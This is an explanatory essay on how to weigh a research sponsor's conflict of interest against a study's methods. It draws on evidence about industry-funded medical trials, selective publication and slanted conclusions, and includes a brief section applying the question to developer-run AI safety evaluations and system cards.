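# How to weigh a sponsor's conflict of interest against a study's methods, with an application to AI safety evaluations

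## What a sponsor's conflict of interest is, and what counts as a study's methods

A conflict of interest in research arises when someone trusted to answer a question truthfully also stands to gain from a particular answer. The standard case is a company that pays for a study of its own product. Researchers have compared such studies with independently funded ones since the mid-1980s, mostly in medicine, and they still disagree about how to interpret the company-funded studies. Some would judge a study only by how the researchers carried it out. Others think readers can learn something from knowing the sponsor, meaning the party that pays for the study or runs it, that even a careful description of the methods leaves out.

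Suppose two trials test the same new migraine drug. Each enrols 400 adults, and a computer assigns half of them to the drug and half to an identical-looking dummy pill (a placebo). Nobody involved knows who is taking which, and after twelve weeks the researchers compare headache days. The two methods sections are practically identical. The drug's maker paid for the first trial, which finds that the drug removes 1.8 headache days a month compared with placebo. A public research agency paid for the second, which finds no benefit, with 0.1 more headache days a month on the drug than on placebo. If each estimate has a margin of error of about one day either way, luck alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred.

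Someone who ignores the funding will average the two trials and conclude that the drug saves a little under a day a month, while someone who throws out the maker's trial will conclude that it does nothing. Giving the maker's trial half the weight of the other produces an estimate of about half a day. This cut in weight is a discount, meaning a reduction made because of who the sponsor is, on top of any reduction for faults in the methods. The argument is over whether the discount should be zero and, if not, how big it should be.

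Doctors do not agree in practice on how much a study's funding should affect its credibility. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 503 American internists abstracts of trials of three made-up drugs, varying both the rigour of the trial and the funder. The internists were less willing to believe and act on industry-funded trials, however rigorous. This worried the researchers, whom the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes as saying that a trial's rigour, and not its funding disclosure, "should be a primary determinant of its credibility". A later experiment among Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found no such reaction. Credibility ratings averaged 4.64 with an industry disclosure and 4.76 without one, a difference that could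 easily be due to chance. The psychiatrists did rate abstracts with positive results lower (4.29) than those with negative results (5.10). Neither experiment shows which doctors were right, because both measured belief and not accuracy.

### Conflict of interest

The usual definition comes from the US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of an advisory report on medicine. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. In the migraine trials, the primary interest is a true answer about the drug, and the maker's secondary interest is sales. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, and they include promotion, recognition and favours to friends as well as money. The report's committee explains that policies concentrate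 on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts people more.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it influences anybody, so saying that a sponsor has one is not an accusation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance on how to report a trial, makes the same point. The public agency can have a conflict too. If the same government would have to buy the migraine drug for its hospitals, a negative result saves it money. Hopewell and colleagues note that non-industry funders with a strong interest in a particular result have sometimes unduly influenced trials, though researchers have studied this much less than industry influence.

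### How a trial guards against bias, and how reviewers check

In the technical sense, bias is a property of a study's results, not of the people who ran it. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, define it as a systematic error, one that would remain on average if researchers repeated the same study many times. Random error comes from chance differences in who enrols. Enlarging a trial reduces random error but not bias, so a very large biased trial gives a very precise but wrong answer.

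A randomised trial guards against bias in several ways. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so on average the two groups start out alike, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. The people recruiting patients must not know the next assignment in advance (allocation concealment), because a doctor who did could delay enrolling a very sick patient until the assignment they preferred came up. Blinding then keeps patients, carers and the people who measure the outcome from knowing who received what. Before the data come in, the researchers write down their main outcome and analysis in a protocol, so that they cannot later pick whichever gives the most favourable result. To measure the effect of being assigned the drug, they count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who stopped taking the pills, since the people who quit may be the ones the drug made ill.

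A Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis shows how much one of these defences, blinding, can matter. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001) reports that two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, one who knew the treatment and one who did not. Neither of the two treatments beat placebo on the blinded neurologists' scores. The unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from one of them, a combination that included plasma exchange, at 6, 12 and 24 months. If the trial had relied on the unblinded scores, it would have reported a treatment effect that was absent from the blinded scores.

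A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on one question. Cochrane is an international network that produces such reviews in health care, and its training slides, *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, divide the work into ten steps. Reviewers settle the question, the eligibility criteria and the methods before they search. They then select studies, extract data, check each study for risk of bias and analyse the results. Where the studies are similar enough, reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Averaging reduces random error but does not remove a bias that the studies share.

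A risk-of-bias assessment is a structured check of the features of a study that could distort its result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out the five domains of RoB 2, the current Cochrane tool for randomised trials: the randomisation process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Reviewers answer factual questions in each domain and rate it as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is normally the same as that of the worst domain. None of the questions is about who funded the study, and whether any should be is disputed. *Antibiotics versus no treatment for asymptomatic bacteriuria*, a review of studies in care homes, used the older version of the tool because it left room for funding and conflicts of interest.

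A study's "methods" can mean only how it answers its question, or can also include the choice of question and comparison and the decision to publish. People who say that only the methods matter often don't say which they mean. Higgins, Altman and Sterne separate asking an appropriate question from answering it without bias, and a risk-of-bias assessment covers only the second. Suppose a company tests its painkiller against too low a dose of a rival drug. The randomisation and blinding may be flawless, and the new drug may really beat that dose, but the result will still mislead doctors about which drug to prescribe. The trial's methods are sound only in the narrow sense. Selective publication, which means publishing studies or outcomes according to their results, also falls partly outside the narrow sense, because a reviewer can look for outcomes missing from a published trial but cannot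 rate a trial that was never published.

Reviewers also work mostly from reports, which can differ from how a study was actually conducted. Higgins, Altman and Sterne cite a survey of 104 researchers who had run double-blind trials. In it, 43% said their data analysts had been blinded, but only 3% of the corresponding articles mentioned this. Higgins, Altman and Sterne consider the researchers' answers unlikely to be true. So although the two migraine trials have the same reported methods, their actual methods may have differed.

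### Funding effects, and why none of these implies the others

A funding effect is a statistical association between who sponsors studies and how often their results or conclusions favour the sponsor. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the idea to social scientists who compared company-funded drug studies with those funded by nonprofits and government agencies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* later confirmed the pattern for drugs and medical devices, and standard risk-of-bias ratings did not explain it. A real comparison closely resembles the migraine example. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, Tamar Oostrom of Ohio State University compared trials of psychiatric drugs that had the same comparators but different sponsors, and a drug did better when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

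These notions are easy to confuse. A conflict of interest can exist without bias, since the migraine drug's maker may have run a sound trial and correctly found that the drug works. Bias can also arise without a conflict of interest. In the multiple sclerosis trial, knowing the treatment was enough to explain the bias, whether or not a sponsor stood to profit. A funding effect could arise without bias in any single trial if companies used early data to pick out the trials they were likely to win. Fries and Krishnan call this practice design bias in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, an awkward name because each of those trials might report the truth. Nobody can observe a funding effect in a single trial, and if companies pay for every study in a field, nobody can measure one there either, because every study carries a conflict of interest and there is nothing to compare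 them with.

Risk-of-bias ratings can similarly mislead readers about whether a trial's result is correct. A trial of surgery may get a poor rating because surgeons usually cannot be blind to the operation they perform, even if its result is right. A trial may also get a good rating for procedures described in its report that the staff did not follow, and its result may be wrong.

### Motive, means and error

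People arguing about sponsored research tend to conflate three questions: whether the sponsor had a motive to skew the result, whether it had the means to do so, and whether the result is wrong. Each question needs different evidence.

A sponsor has a motive, in the sense used here, if it stood to gain, whether or not anyone acted on that motive. A funding statement is often enough to establish this, but not always. Hopewell and colleagues report a review of 200 trials in which 54 declared only not-for-profit funding, but 26 of those had undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation. The funding label on the public agency's migraine trial is therefore worth checking too. The National Academies' committee advises against trying to find out what people actually intended. Research involves too many small judgments for an outsider to reconstruct the reasons behind them, and a serious attempt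 would be intrusive and slow.

A sponsor's means of influencing a study depend on how much control it has over the work. Hopewell and colleagues reprint two funding statements that show how widely this varies. In one trial the funders, among them the Wellcome Trust, had no part in the design, the data, the analysis or the decision to publish. In the other, the drug company Merck had a role in every stage through the writing of the report, and its employees were among the authors. The second arrangement is common. A survey of authors from 200 trials fully funded by industry found that the funder had helped to design 87% of them, analyse 73% and report 87%. Yet in the review of 200 trials, half of the publications did not describe the funder's role. Hopewell and colleagues think it unclear whether the commercial source of the money matters less than the kind and degree of influence that comes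 with it. If influence is what matters, a company that only provides money presents a much smaller problem than one that also keeps the data.

Whether the result is wrong depends on the drug, and cannot be settled by showing that the company had a motive or the means to distort it. A critic who points out that the company paid for the study has shown only a motive. The company usually replies that nobody has found a fault in the study, but this shows only that no fault is visible in the report. The committee rejects a version of this reply, "judge my decision and not my financial interests", on practical grounds. Most people who depend on research cannot judge whether it is sound, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, where a researcher could give plausible reasons for either choice.

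A sponsor's motive and means can therefore affect the strength of a study's evidence without proving anything. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reported result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A sponsor with the motive and the means to get a favourable report out of a useless drug makes that report more probable when the drug is useless, so the report is weaker evidence that the drug works. If the maker of the migraine drug had published the finding of no benefit, that finding would be stronger evidence, because the sponsor's motive could hardly explain it. A finding like this, from a sponsor that would have gained from the opposite one, is called a result against interest.

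So far, the reader knows that the maker had a motive, but not who held the data in either trial. At least one of the estimates is probably off by more than chance would explain, though not necessarily the maker's. If many patients in the public trial skipped their pills, a drug that works would have looked useless.

### The same question in AI safety

Companies that build AI systems raise a version of the two-trial problem, often with the second trial missing. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon, and for unwanted behaviour. It publishes the results of this developer-run evaluation in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its capabilities and risks. Some developers also bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests their systems or practices but may depend on them for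 money or access. An alarming result can delay a product, which gives the developer a motive to favour reassuring results. The developer also has the means, because it chooses the tests, writes the system card and decides how much effort goes into elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A reader who has only a low score on a dangerous task cannot tell whether the model is unable to do it or the testers stopped trying too soon.

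## How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

The results of two migraine trials could differ for many reasons. Researchers have to sort large numbers of studies by funder and count the favourable results in each group to find out whether company money generally goes with such results. The best-known count is a Cochrane review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2012 and updated in 2017. The update draws on 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

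A result counted as favourable if it favoured the sponsor's product, and a conclusion counted as favourable if the paper's overall judgement favoured the product. This is a yes-or-no classification, so a small advantage counts the same as a large one. Researchers also define "favourable" differently. Some require a statistically significant advantage, while others ask doctors to judge which drug an abstract favours.

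The review reports risk ratios. Each is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of other studies favour a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies do. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| What Cochrane compared | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
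|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The harms result is inconclusive because its confidence interval ranges from industry studies reporting favourable harms results a third less often than other studies to reporting them nearly three times as often. The 2012 version of the review put the harms ratio at 1.87, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

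The ratio of 0.83 for agreement means that if the conclusions matched the results in 90 of every 100 independent papers, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 industry papers. Readers can correct for that kind of slant if they check the results instead of reading only the last paragraph.

The review's central finding is that differences in methods, as usually assessed, did not explain the difference in results. Industry and non-industry studies had similar risks of bias from the way researchers generated the random sequence, concealed the allocation, followed up patients and selected outcomes to report. The industry studies did better on blinding, which should if anything have made their results less favourable, since poor blinding tends to exaggerate benefits. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review by Lexchin, Bero and colleagues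 (2003), also found that none of the 13 studies that assessed methods rated those of industry-funded research as poorer.

Lundh and colleagues attribute the gap to an industry bias. There is good evidence that the usual checks don't account for it, but this doesn't show that the whole gap is bias. Earlier comparisons often compared trials of different drugs, doses and patients, so some of the gap might reflect real differences between the drugs.

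The 2025 guidance on trials still cites Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 for conclusions, both in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, on writing trial protocols, and in EQUATOR Network's *5a. Funding*, on reporting funding.

### When both makers test the same two drugs

Head-to-head trials compare two active drugs. They are a useful test of sponsor bias because two rival makers cannot both be right if each claims its own drug is better for the same patients at the same doses.

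*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics, which are drugs for schizophrenia. Drug companies had helped to pay for 33 of the trials. The researchers took 30 abstracts of the company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They never disagreed about the winner, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The sponsor's drug won at about the same rate in the peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21). Where different companies had sponsored trials of the same pair of drugs, the overall conclusions contradicted each other.

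The 2012 Cochrane review found a similar pattern more widely. AAFP reports that trials paid for by the test drug's maker favoured that drug 4.64 times as often as trials paid for by the comparison drug's maker, although the confidence interval was wide, from 2.08 to 10.32.

These contradictions might lie in the data or only in how the abstracts describe them. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht et al., 2009), which shares some authors with the abstract study, pooled symptom scores from 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. The pooled scores did not show the circular ranking in the earlier paper's title. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points and risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2, on a scale from 30 to 210. Leaving out the company-funded trials did not change the results, and the sponsor made a significant difference for only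 one pair of drugs, clozapine and risperidone. Aripiprazole lost to olanzapine in two trials sponsored by aripiprazole's own maker.

Leucht and colleagues think that sponsors highlight their own drug's benefits in a trial's abstract. A meta-analysis avoids this by choosing in advance which outcome to extract. Their finding is less reassuring because they left out unblinded trials, which they had previously found to favour the sponsor. Many pairs of drugs also had only a few trials, so the test for a sponsor effect could have missed a small or moderate one.

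### Comparisons that found little or no effect

Researchers have had the same argument about statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found that head-to-head statin trials tended to favour the sponsor's product. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, suspected that real differences between statins, and between doses of the same statin, had produced this pattern. They combined 183 trials in a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share and so can estimate the effect of each drug at each dose. They then checked whether industry-sponsored trials found larger reductions in LDL cholesterol than other trials did.

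The average difference was 1.77 mg/dL, with a 95% interval from −11.12 to 7.66. Statins typically lower LDL by tens of mg/dL, so the best estimate of the sponsor's effect is small, but the interval does not rule out a moderate one. Only 37 of the 183 trials had no industry sponsor. LDL is a laboratory measurement, which leaves much less room for judgment than a rating of psychotic symptoms. A null result for LDL does not show that statin makers avoided favouring their own drugs when they wrote their conclusions.

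A broader approach is to compare trials within the same meta-analysis, since they address roughly the same treatment and condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight studies that did this, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it. The review divided the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from other trials, so a value below 1 means the commercially funded trials reported a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear difference between the two groups.

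That average combines two groups of studies with different results. In studies that assessed only whether funding was commercial, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). In studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. If independent trials of a treatment gave an odds ratio of 0.70, trials with a high risk of funder influence would give about 0.62. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it more credible, but they still say the result needs confirmation.

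A larger project may show whether commercial funding has an average effect. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes COMFIT, a database of 4,936 trials. The preliminary ratio for commercial funding was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which suggests an average effect, but it came from about a fifth of the data and was not the main analysis. More than a third of the trials in the database did not report who funded them.

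Results also vary by field. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies. Five found an association between industry funding and positive outcomes, and six did not. Most of the 11 drew their trials from arbitrarily selected sources, so the split may be due more to sampling than to anything about surgery. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

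Nutrition research shows a much stronger association, at least for drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when the study had no industry funding. Among the 35 studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry funding reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

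In animal research, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse of the usual pattern in measured effects. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored papers reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others. That difference could be due to chance (the interval for the risk ratio was 0.99 to 1.60), but here too the papers' conclusions did not follow the same pattern as their measurements.

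### The innocent explanations

Companies can get favourable results for legitimate reasons other than using early data to choose products likely to succeed. They may fund different questions, such as whether a drug beats placebo, while public agencies ask which of two established drugs to use. They can also afford larger trials.

Trial size matters because a result is often counted as favourable only if it is statistically significant. Suppose a drug truly improves symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with 300 patients in each group would detect this about 96% of the time, but a trial with 30 in each group would detect it only about a fifth of the time. Among the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, those without company money had between nine and 113 patients per group. Sponsored trials could therefore be "positive" more often even if nobody had distorted anything.

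The best test of these explanations compares trials of the same drugs with different funders. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) does this for double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to show much, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across many sets of drugs.

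Oostrom found that a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial, a 49% increase over the baseline of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement and 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial. Oostrom defined sponsorship broadly, counting a drug as sponsored even if the only link was an author's tie to the company.

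Companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker comparators, and these innocent explanations account for part of the difference. A raw comparison of industry trials with other trials therefore overstates the effect of sponsorship. But neither explanation can account for a difference that remains when the trials compare the same drugs. Trial size does not explain it well either, because a larger trial gives a more precise estimate, not a systematically higher one.

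Oostrom also checked whether timing explained the effect, since a company might fund a drug's early trials, with results that were favourable by chance, while other funders paid for later, less favourable ones. The effect was similar after allowing for the time since approval, and in trials run only after approval. Allowing for dose, trial length, enrolment and the patients' age, sex and initial severity made little difference. Most of the gap arose because trials with results favourable to the maker's drug were more likely to be published. The published record would therefore have misled readers even if the individual trials were sound.

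Oostrom's result conflicts with Leucht and colleagues' finding that sponsorship barely affected the scores in antipsychotic trials. The two analyses differ in ways that could affect their results. Oostrom included antidepressants, pooled the sponsor's effect across many sets of drugs, and could compare unpublished trials with published ones. Leucht and colleagues tested for an effect within pairs of drugs and looked for signs of missing trials in the pattern of published results. Oostrom's design is better suited to detecting a moderate effect, but the size of the effect she found may not apply to other areas of medicine.

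The possibility that companies simply back better drugs is a weaker explanation for favourable conclusions than for favourable results. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) found that trials funded by for-profit organisations had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the experimental drug as the treatment of choice, compared with trials funded by nonprofits (confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). Neither the size of the treatment effect nor the adverse events accounted for this difference, though they should have if companies were merely backing better drugs.

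It is harder to rule out in general that sponsored trials address different questions from other trials. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials of an epilepsy drug, found a strong association between who had funded a trial and what the trial compared the drug with. Naci and colleagues found no such difference in how often statin trials used a placebo control, which was about 44% for industry trials and about 43% for the rest. Even Oostrom could adjust only for recorded features. If a company knows which patients respond best to its drug and recruits more of them, both it and its rival might report true results for the people they studied.

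### What an average says about a single study

Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 allows a rough estimate of how many favourable results are due to sponsorship. If sponsors and independent funders studied equally good products, and sponsorship only ever turned unfavourable results into favourable ones, about 21% of the favourable results in industry-sponsored studies (1 − 1/1.27) would have been unfavourable without sponsorship. Both assumptions probably fail to some extent, and if companies do pick better drugs, the true share is lower.

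The calculation does not show which studies make up the 21%, so the migraine drug maker's trial may or may not be one of them. The ratio also does not show how many headache days to subtract from the trial's estimate, because it measures how often results were favourable and not by how much.

The average also mixes sponsors who only provided money with sponsors who ran the trial, so it may be wrong for both. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) covered 82 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the drug in 81% of the trials where the funder owned the data and the publication rights, and in 63% of those where it did not. With so few trials, some of that gap may be due to chance, but Nejstgaard and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. A reader who knows who controlled the migraine trial's data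 can therefore use a more relevant average than the one for all industry trials.

The average rate at which sponsored studies favour the sponsor is most useful for judging how surprising a result is. When 27 of 30 abstracts favour the sponsor's drug, and the winner changes with the sponsor, a reader learns very little about the drug from another win, because they could have expected it from the sponsor's name.

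## How a sponsor's interest can enter a study

Cochrane found that industry trials do about as well as other trials on the usual checks of methods, but favour the sponsor more often. If part of that gap is bias, it probably enters in ways those checks don't cover. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who worked on the Cochrane review, said a sponsor can influence what researchers ask, how they design and run the study, and what they publish. She calls the process a "cycle of bias" because publications then prompt new questions.

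### Before the study begins

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how companies influence the choice of research questions. According to the University of Sydney (2018), industry tended to favour questions about things it could sell in 19 of them.

The sugar industry's work on tooth decay shows how far a sponsor can influence what gets studied. By 1950 the industry's research foundation knew of evidence that sugar damaged teeth, and its annual report gave its aim as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses internal documents to trace what the industry did after a US government institute began planning a national programme against tooth decay in 1966. The industry helped pay for research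 on a vaccine and on an enzyme that would break up plaque. In 1969 it held a panel meeting attended by eight of the nine members of the committee setting the institute's priorities, then sent the institute a report on what to study. The paper compares that report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and finds that 78% of the report went into the call. The call left out ways of getting people to eat less sugar.

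The institute's own scientists had already looked into enzymes and vaccines, so the overlap doesn't prove that the industry changed anyone's mind. But a dentist who won a grant under the programme would have truthfully named a government funder, and readers of the paper would have had no reason to think of the sugar industry.

It is unclear how common this is. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that some researchers find that commercial ties have skewed academic research agendas, while others find little or no effect. Both groups rely on case studies, or on surveys and interviews whose respondents may not notice what has influenced them.

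Once the research question is settled, a sponsor can still choose a comparison that favors its drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of trials. Most of the industry-funded trials in that overview compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. These comparisons could not have shown that a competitor's drug was better.

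Dosing rules can give a new drug a subtler advantage. Timothée Olivier and colleagues examined trials that tested cancer drugs against each other, and MDedge reports that more than half had rules favouring the new drug. The rules covered when doctors could change the dose and when they could give growth factors, which help blood counts recover during treatment. If doctors can give more of this support to patients on the new drug, those patients may tolerate fuller doses, and the drug may look better than it would under equal rules.

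The choice of patients can also affect a study's result. Oostrom describes a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. A 1996 meta-analysis had found it effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. The two sides made criticisms that could both be right. The trial's researchers said earlier studies had used too low a dose of the comparison drugs and might not have been properly blinded. Critics of the trial replied that its patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't expect it to help such people.

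### Outcomes and analysis

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes. If researchers can choose the main one after seeing the results, even a useless drug can appear to work. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual significance threshold, it has about a 22% chance of significantly beating placebo on at least one.

Bero and her collaborators found this kind of switching when they compared a drug company's internal documents with its published trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for nerve pain. In some papers, a statistically significant outcome replaced the one named in advance. According to the National Academies, seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials were never published, four papers reported outcomes selectively, and 11 reported analyses selectively.

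Researchers can also keep the outcome and change the analysis. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged negative. The only journal article about them pooled their data and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses, the drug's advantage was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have produced a significant benefit.

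The difference came from how the article handled patients who had dropped out. The planned main analysis used each dropout's last recorded score, whereas the article used a statistical model that draws on all the available scores. Many statisticians prefer that model, so someone reading only the article would have had little reason to object. The article reported the two trials' separate, non-significant results, but only from the fifth page of its results section onwards, and not in the abstract.

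Sometimes a critic needs the raw data as well as the protocol. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of paroxetine in depressed adolescents originally reported that the drug clearly beat placebo. *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry-funded trials and non-industry-funded trials* describes a 2015 reanalysis, which found that the drug was no better than placebo on any efficacy outcome named in advance and that the company had played down serious harms.

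### Trials that never reach a journal

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application, and must report the results using the methods it planned. The FDA's files therefore include trials that doctors never hear about. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 registered trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. They searched for matching journal articles and wrote to the drug's maker if they found none. They found articles for 51 of the trials and none for the other 23.

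The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, which the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

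The published articles gave an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the full record. They overstated the average benefit by 32%, and the benefit of individual drugs by 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full record.

Turner and colleagues' figures also show roughly where the inflation came from. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. A reader who corrected every misleading article would therefore have removed less than half of the error.

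The standard statistical check, a funnel plot, would not have helped either. It graphs each trial's result against its precision, and it usually looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided, although 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were unpublished. This is probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Similarly, if the maker of the migraine drug had shelved three failed trials before publishing its successful one, the published paper would read the same.

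Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the trials or journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article covering several trials, so some of the 23 had technically been published. Two other findings make it hard to blame only the journals. Oostrom found that a good result for a drug raised a trial's chance of publication much more when the drug's maker was involved, whereas a journal's bias against dull results should affect all trials. Bero described a set of internal documents showing that a company would publish only statistically significant results.

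Oostrom also tried to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials comes from missing studies. Her estimate ranges from about half to 90%, depending on how many unseen trials one assumes exist. The trial features she could measure accounted for only about 4%. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the first assumes that the unseen trials resemble the unpublished ones she did find. They still suggest that scrutinising the design of a published psychiatric trial would miss most of the sponsorship effect.

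The problem has since shrunk, at least for antidepressants. Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Articles openly reported 47% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, up from 11% in the older group, and the inflation in the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell to about zero when they counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Most of the remaining secrecy concerned vilazodone, which had five unpublished negative trials. In the meantime, journals and the US government had begun requiring companies to register trials publicly, which probably explains some of the improvement.

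### Wording and authorship

Slanted conclusions are clearest in review articles, which interpret existing research. Bero and a colleague examined reviews of the health effects of secondhand smoke and checked whether the topic, year, peer review or sponsor was associated with the conclusion. Only the sponsor was, and the odds of a review concluding that secondhand smoke was harmless were almost 90 times as high when the tobacco industry sponsored it.

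Readers can check a conclusion against the evidence, but they can't as easily guard against authors who aren't named. Company authorship is often open. Among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 59% had authors from industry, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. In ghostwriting, however, unnamed company staff draft or shape a paper that outside academics then sign, as Monsanto's employees appear to have done with a safety review of the weedkiller glyphosate. Named academics may also have less control than readers assume. Bero and her colleagues surveyed academic authors on industry-funded drug trials, and only a third of the 80 who answered said that the authors had the final say over what appeared in the paper.

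Reading a paper more carefully won't reveal that it was ghostwritten. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that researchers can examine how tobacco companies shaped scientific results only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. Most industries have never had to release anything comparable, so readers can infer little from the known cases about how common ghostwriting is.

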